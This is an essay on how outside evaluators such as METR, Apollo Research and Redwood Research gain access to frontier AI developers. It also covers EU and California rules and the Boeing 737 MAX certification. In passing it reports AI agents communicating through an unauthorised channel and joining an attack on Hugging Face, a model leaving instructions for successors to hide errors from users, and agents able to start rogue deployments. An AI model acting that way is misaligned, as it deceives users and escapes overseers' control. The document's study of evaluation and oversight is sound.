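The pilot exercise of early 2026 extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. In its May report, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small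 rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could remove its own non-public information, and could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it. Readers can't tell, then, whether a fifth company took part and left.

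METR also admitted that needing good working relationships with the companies had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stood by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that a company can influence an evaluator without the right to approve its report.

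The new terms did not immediately become standard. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it more access than it had for o3, supplying the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning text. But METR had no more freedom to publish, because OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the summary it released (METR, 2026).

### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk report

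In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' work might speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Claude had become too good at most of Anthropic's tests of this ability for the scores to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

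METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on 8 May, found the evidence inadequate. In the survey of 16 employees, the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

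Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also pointed out that questioning only the employees who had reported more risk could bias the result. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on those employees, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

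METR also questioned the threshold itself. If a model did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of the research, it would not have replaced the researchers, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously. Ruling out full automation therefore did not rule out the danger that Anthropic was worried about.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report (METR, 2026).

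Anthropic's survey of its employees was not a good measure of the risk, even though they knew the model and the work better than anyone outside the company. METR needed access to learn how Anthropic had worded the questions and that an answer was missing. With that information, any competent survey researcher could have made most of METR's criticisms. METR also drew on its own earlier experiments, which had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI helps with their work. It acknowledged that it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check whether AI research was a good early indicator for those fields. A specialist firm such as SecureBio could have filled this gap.

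METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. An outside evaluator had publicly disputed the developer's expert judgement, as access is supposed to allow. Anthropic still decided what the threshold should be and whether the evidence was good enough to keep using the model.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

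METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI's agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and hundreds eventually joined the attack, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters reported that OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and that METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The researchers said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said some of their decisions about the text reflected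 a concern that a harsher report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

While the inquiry was being arranged, the same two nonprofits were already trying out embedded evaluation at OpenAI, with outsiders working inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August, each nonprofit sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and could not take their OpenAI devices off the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers were not free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

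### Pledges in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes the passage in which he lists the evaluators' tasks as checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators this access.

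On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined. One of the four safety measures in the one-page document encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was voluntary, and the government left the companies to decide how the reviews should work.

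Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or publish. The work would include adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, and Anthropic would pay for it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture had also been running a joint business group since December 2025.

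That relationship conflicts with a condition evaluators proposed in an open letter in September, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. They also asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, agreed that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Anthropic could have avoided doubts about bias by choosing another evaluator, though Faculty's commercial ties don't prove that its reports will be biased.

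### The dispute over publication

In October two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. But Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without such control. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators as they worked, and another would have barred evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

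Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot had not been free to disclose this.

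Evaluators may need the same information to judge the risk, and an outsider who can't see what the company removed has difficulty telling whether it was a trade secret or just embarrassing. The negotiations fit the prediction that developers hoping to shape the rules would allow testing but try to control publication. Anthropic's next step counts somewhat against that explanation.

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access on 15 October, it gave up the right to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

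METR was the only evaluator on these terms. CNA reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, was in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Expertise doesn't determine an evaluator's tier. SecureBio had tested frontier models for years and probably knew more about pathogens than METR did, but it still needed permission to publish.

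### OpenAI's dismissals and its four agreements

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the three had broken the company's rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two nonprofits investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

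OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it remained committed to embedded evaluation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who gives an evaluator too much information may break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing what the employees shared. But even a fair dismissal could make other employees more cautious, and evaluators depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out.

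On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators:

- Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It will examine whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred inside OpenAI and whether the company could detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The two were still discussing a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
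- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

Access to training can reveal problems that a test shortly before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that its test of GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI separately reported that during training the same model had begun leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. The two findings are compatible because Apollo was comparing models, not reconstructing how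 OpenAI had trained this one. An evaluator would need the training records to discover such a problem independently.

The terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator at different companies.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of OpenAI's o3, 2025 | One unreleased model | Two to three weeks at most | OpenAI approves reports on tests before release |
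| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and how companies use and monitor them | One month | Companies can remove their own non-public information but cannot block the report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | Three weeks | Public summary only; evaluators cannot disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | No veto; METR can publicly challenge narrow redactions |
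| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | One chapter of a risk report | One review | Anthropic approves publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four claims about scheming | Four months | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Misbehaviour in one training run | First phase covers one run | METR publishes after OpenAI removes confidential information |
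| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Models during training | During training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI; Goodfire also publishes some |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics said these pilots fell well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Korbak, who called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

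Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its six researchers may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. To publish something an employee told them, they must either confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Apollo can also explain how a redaction weakens the evidence for a conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that such redactions could still make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

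Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them. But on his blog, thezvi, he objected that none of them covers the main task in Amodei's proposal, checking whether a company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned work in 2027 comes closest, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

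OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement, which said this would help outsiders "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The access is much deeper than in 2025, but it does not match what Altman promised. OpenAI also can't blame the gap on evaluators' lack of expertise, since it chose them for their ability to find what its own staff had missed.

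### Money and the size of the teams

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem with outside evaluation was who would pay for it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models and use of them. Refusing payment avoids one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers' willingness to give it access.

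METR has less trouble raising money. In August 2026 it reported about $71m in new commitments over six months. That is roughly four-fifths of UK AISI's yearly budget before its autumn increase and about seven times CAISI's $10m, although METR may spend the money over several years. Beth Barnes, now METR's chief executive, said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers. The shortage of people who can do the work gives some support to the second premise of the expertise explanation. But METR, an organisation outside the developers, had built a team that two leading developers wanted to invite in.

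Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives METR's team as many documents as an employee would have, and the team has to read them while designing its own tests. Krell expected the team to find real problems in the areas it had time to reach and to miss others.

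Six people working about 1,700 hours each can do about 10,200 hours of work a year. That is at least five times the outside testing that OpenAI probably bought for GPT-4, and a small METR team needed only about two months to find the weaknesses in Anthropic's survey. A team of this size can investigate a few important claims thoroughly, but it cannot assure the public that nothing else is wrong, so Krell's objection holds for a full audit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, added that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

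Gyges raised two objections that hiring more staff would not resolve. First, METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Second, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's evidence counts somewhat against the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because METR needed Anthropic's consent to publish that criticism.

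Outsiders had already proposed rules that would reduce this dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. It also recommended a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

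## The EU code and California's laws: rules written without the models

The European Union and California both made safety frameworks part of their law without first testing unreleased models. If writing rules on catastrophic risk required access to such models, these texts would not exist, or would be clearly worse than the policies the companies wrote for themselves.

### Who drafted the EU code

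The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, explains that legislators left the details to a code of practice because the technology was so new. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

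The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these rules, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The nine included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds.

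According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on each draft. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round. The description of the process mentions drafts, surveys and meetings, but no access to unreleased models. Some drafters may have worked with such models earlier in their careers, since they described themselves as having experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

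Three members of the European Parliament questioned the Commission about how it was choosing the chairs and how they could produce an adequate code in so little time (Euronews, 2024). The drafters finished in about nine months.

The separate workshops give the expertise explanation some support, because the drafters evidently needed to hear from the companies in more depth than from anyone else. But the drafters decided which of the companies' advice to take.

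### Thresholds in the EU code

Under the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, the developer must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must justify that finding to the AI Office.

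The code's rule on thresholds closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy. A developer must define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must lie above what the model can already do. In its policy, Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model, but it only partly kept that promise. A company that has signed the code would have to explain such a shortfall to a regulator.

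Both texts also call for a safety margin. Anthropic set its margin at a factor of six in effective compute. The code requires only that the margin be appropriate and allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get round. On this point the company's text was more precise than the outsiders', as the expertise explanation would predict.

The drafters were much more specific about security. A developer must protect its model against attackers that include a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1m and its own hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Computer security specialists could supply such detail without having seen a new model, and the code refers developers to RAND's report on preventing model theft.

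A defender could conclude that the drafters were precise where outsiders had the knowledge and vague where only developers had it. That is a reasonable explanation for the missing figure on safety margins, but it does not explain why developers also decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice Anderljung and his co-authors had wanted regulators to make. The chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, so they were limited by more than a lack of knowledge.

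Even the code's general standards refer partly to the industry. The code defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. This definition helps against a company that does less than its rivals, but not if all of them set their thresholds too high. To address this, the drafters often required the "state of the art", which they defined as going beyond best practice.

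### SB 1047 and the veto

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of at least $100m, and some modified versions of them. An early draft would have created a state body to oversee the developers, according to the summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

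The most controversial requirement was a kill switch. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have legally required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and to have a written safety protocol, before it began to train a covered model. The nearest counterpart in a company framework was Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic would have decided for itself whether they were.

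SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. No company could have imposed this requirement on other firms through its own framework.

ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener presented the bill as a way to write large AI companies' existing commitments into law. Much of the industry still opposed it, which is understandable because the bill went well beyond those commitments. A company may also oppose a law that only repeats its promises, because it can't revise the law when those promises become inconvenient.

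Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Testing unreleased models could help legislators find a better measure of danger than size and cost, but Newsom did not say that only the developers could write the law.

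### What SB 53 added

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts from universities and a think tank to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, drew on research and on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. It was not fully independent of the EU code. Bengio and Anderljung, two of the code's nine drafters, reviewed the report, and a third, Anka Reuel, helped write it.

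Wiener tried again with SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) names three outside groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the law adopts key elements of the experts' report.

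*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has annual revenue above $500m. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, but the law does not specify the thresholds.

The legislature did set a threshold for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for damage. Legislators could choose it without testing a model, because they were deciding how much harm society should regard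 as catastrophic.

The rule on changing a framework shows how much control the companies kept. Anthropic's own procedure required its board to approve changes. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law required Anthropic to explain the decision publicly, but not to keep the pledge.

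Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which companies the law covers. In May 2026, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI put only three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, as CSIS reported. The real number may well be higher. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and the developer has the best records of both. This gives developers an advantage, but a state can require them to disclose the information.

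The two sets of rules differ most in their treatment of incidents and outside review.

| Duty | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Reporting on models | Unredacted report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release | Public summary by the day of release; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
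| Outside evaluation | Required, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders |
| Penalties and powers | The Commission can demand information and access, and can have models recalled | Up to $1m per violation, including failure to follow the company's own framework |
| Left to the developer | Capability thresholds, safety margins and the acceptable level of risk | Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger |

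The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how the reporting rules differ. The EU code appears to require a report within five days, since it counts cyberattacks involving a developer's model as serious breaches. SB 53 defines critical incidents much more narrowly. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it would require a report only if a model had deceived its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that met the test.

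SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report dangers to the authorities. A company could promise this in its own framework, but it could not give employees the right to sue if it broke the promise.

### Making companies follow their own plans

SB 53 is an example of management-based regulation, which the scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in 2003. Regulators often either prescribe a technology, such as a filter on a factory chimney, or limit an outcome, such as the amount of pollution. The first method works well when one solution suits most firms, and the second when the regulator can measure the outcome. If neither is true, the regulator can require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it.

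Food safety rules often work this way. Food processors identify and monitor the points where contamination could enter, because inspectors can't test every item or design a suitable process for every factory.

The approach suits frontier AI for similar reasons. Safeguards that work on one model may fail on the next, and nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Management-based regulation lets firms write the plans because they know their own operations best, which is part of the expertise explanation. But the government still requires a plan and decides what it has to cover, who can see it and what happens if the firm ignores it.

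Such rules are likely to fail when a firm's interests differ sharply from the public's, or when the regulator can't tell a serious plan from paperwork. Both problems are plausible here. A developer earns the revenue from an early release, while other people would suffer much of the harm from an attack. SB 53 also gives no agency the job of approving a company's thresholds.

A further problem is that the penalty for breaking a framework encourages companies to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to enforce. A court could check whether Anthropic had followed its 2023 test for autonomous replication, which had a numerical pass mark. It would be much harder to prove that a model had "substantially" increased the risk of misuse, which was Anthropic's wording for weapons. The penalty is also small, at $1m, or less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need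 a framework.

### Did the lawmakers only copy the companies?

Defenders of the expertise explanation can claim that these laws prove it right. SB 53 records that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. It also cites Oxford researchers who found substantial alignment between the companies' frameworks and the EU code. On this view, lawmakers copied difficult work that the developers had already done.

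Lawmakers copied the basic structure, although METR had designed much of it from outside the companies. But the same passage of SB 53 also says that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, which is why the legislature made reporting compulsory. Lawmakers also added deadlines, penalties and protections for employees. Even the transparency framework that Anthropic proposed for legislators in 2025 left out security measures, which every other set of rules in CSIS's comparison contained. None of these additions depended on access to an unreleased model.

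Lawmakers added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, lost the same requirement after fierce opposition. A complete lack of outside experts can't explain these removals, because METR and other evaluators were already testing frontier models by then. CSIS describes such provisions as fragile when industry opposes them, which fits the view that developers wanted to shape the law.

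In Europe, the industry argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. This was a serious legal point, because the Act allows a developer's own staff to do evaluations. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived, but with exceptions for similar models and for developers that searched for an evaluator and failed to find one.

Developers have supported some binding rules. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. In its June 2026 blueprint, it proposed a federal law that would be based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 and would replace state rules on the same risks. It also listed American companies' participation in the EU code among the foundations to build on. In a commentary on the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could override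 working state laws before the federal government had the tests and standards to replace them.

Eight days later, Anthropic went further and proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The proposal is much stricter than SB 53, which counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted only to forestall regulation. It would have been stronger evidence a few years earlier, before members of Congress had drafted a federal bill.

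### The AI Office's powers and the Illinois audit

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements for access, but the Commission's AI Office can require it by law, which addresses the expertise explanation's first premise, that only developers had the models. By late 2026 these powers had been in force for only a few months, too little time to judge whether the Office would challenge a developer's thresholds.

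When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the nine drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They praised the existing technical staff, but said there were too few of them and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted the Office to copy UK AISI's higher pay, faster hiring and recruiting trips to California.

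The drafters assumed that the strictest rules would apply to between five and 15 developers. A unit of 100 would then have roughly seven to 20 people for each developer, more than METR's team of six at Anthropic. But the drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make exceptions, so that staff could concentrate on the most advanced models.

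The lack of expertise matters most in enforcement. The AI Office has to decide whether a company's thresholds are "appropriate" and whether its tests were good enough. Without its own specialists, it would have to hire contractors or rely on the company's explanation. The EU nevertheless wrote its rules before it had the staff its own drafters thought necessary, while Britain built a large testing institute and wrote no binding rules. If expertise were the main thing governments needed to write rules, Britain would have been more likely than the EU to write them first.

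Illinois tried to solve the checking problem by making audits compulsory. A CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026 reported that the state had recently approved SB 315, which requires large developers to use independent evaluators and places duties on the evaluators too. SB 315 otherwise resembles SB 53, with the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. OpenAI's federal proposal also included annual independent audits.

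Khan criticizes the audits in OpenAI's proposal because they would test whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Such an audit can show that a company broke its commitments, but it can't correct a threshold that the company set too high. A legislature or regulator would still have to decide where the threshold should be.

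## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, must approve a new aircraft design before an American manufacturer can sell it. Manufacturers know far more about their aircraft than the FAA does, so the agency lets their employees do much of the work of certifying that a design meets the government's rules. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of how this practice, called delegated certification, can fail.

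### Why the FAA delegates

Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which a panel of outside experts completed in 2024. In 2005 the FAA expanded the powers it could give to whole companies. A company with these powers has a unit whose members approve designs and witness tests on the agency's behalf. They remain the company's employees, but are legally distinct from it and must act independently while doing this work. Boeing received these powers in 2009, and by 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 members.

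The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conducted the main congressional inquiry and published its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in 2020. The committee said the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because the agency has limited staff and the manufacturers' engineers know the particular product. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons, and the FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and to examine new or safety-critical ones itself.

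The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 Boeing representatives. That is more than 60 representatives per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work to do.

The shortage was partly the government's choice. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing its staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features. The FAA had people who understood the danger of delegating too much, but it didn't follow their advice.

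### A simple model of delegation

Economists have studied this problem since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s on when a principal, such as a regulator, should let a better-informed agent, such as a firm, make a decision. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares delegating the decision with asking the agent for advice. A simple version of these models shows the trade-off.

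Suppose a regulator must decide how strict a safeguard should be. The right level depends on technical facts that the firm knows. The regulator knows only that the right level lies within a range of width 1, and considers every point in that range equally likely. The loss from a wrong decision is the square of its distance from the right level, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If the regulator decides alone, its best choice is the middle of the range. Its average loss is then the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible right levels are. If those levels are spread evenly over a range of width 1, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

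If the firm decides, it uses what it knows, but it chooses a level that is too low by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, because it has to pay for the safeguard. The regulator's loss is then always *b*², so delegation is better when *b*² is less than 1/12, or when the bias is below about 0.29.

If the regulator gains better access to the firm and can halve the range, the variance falls by three quarters, to 1/48 or about 0.021, and the largest bias at which delegation is still better falls to about 0.14. If the firm's bias stays at 0.2, the regulator should delegate before it gains access but decide for itself afterwards, because it then needs the firm less.

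The regulator can also set a minimum standard and let the firm choose anything above it. Holmström showed that in a setting like this one, it is best to let the agent choose within fixed limits. The best minimum here is above the bottom of the range by *b*, the firm's bias. It is sometimes too strict, but it rules out the firm's most lax choices. If the range has width 1, this minimum reduces the average loss from *b*² to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. The table gives the average losses for a firm with a bias of 0.2.

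| Who decides | Range of width 1 | Range of width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Firm alone | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Firm, above the best minimum standard | 0.029 | 0.019 |

When the range has a width of 1, delegation with the best minimum standard is better than deciding alone up to a bias of 0.5, compared with 0.29 without a minimum. To set the minimum, the regulator needs to know the possible range and the firm's bias, but it doesn't need the firm's technical knowledge.

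A firm that wants a lax rule has a reason to slant its advice to the regulator, which makes the advice less useful. Dessein found that delegating the decision is better than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the regulator's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the regulator worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One possible reason is that a regulator who can't judge a proposal may reject good ones, and a firm that fears rejection may change what it proposes.

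These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the firm knows the right level exactly, the regulator knows the size of the firm's bias, and there is only one decision. The regulator can't investigate further, punish the firm or learn from earlier cases. The model also treats being too strict as exactly as bad as being too lax by the same amount, which is a poor description of catastrophic risk. If lax errors can kill hundreds of people and strict ones only cost money, the regulator should accept less bias than the model suggests.

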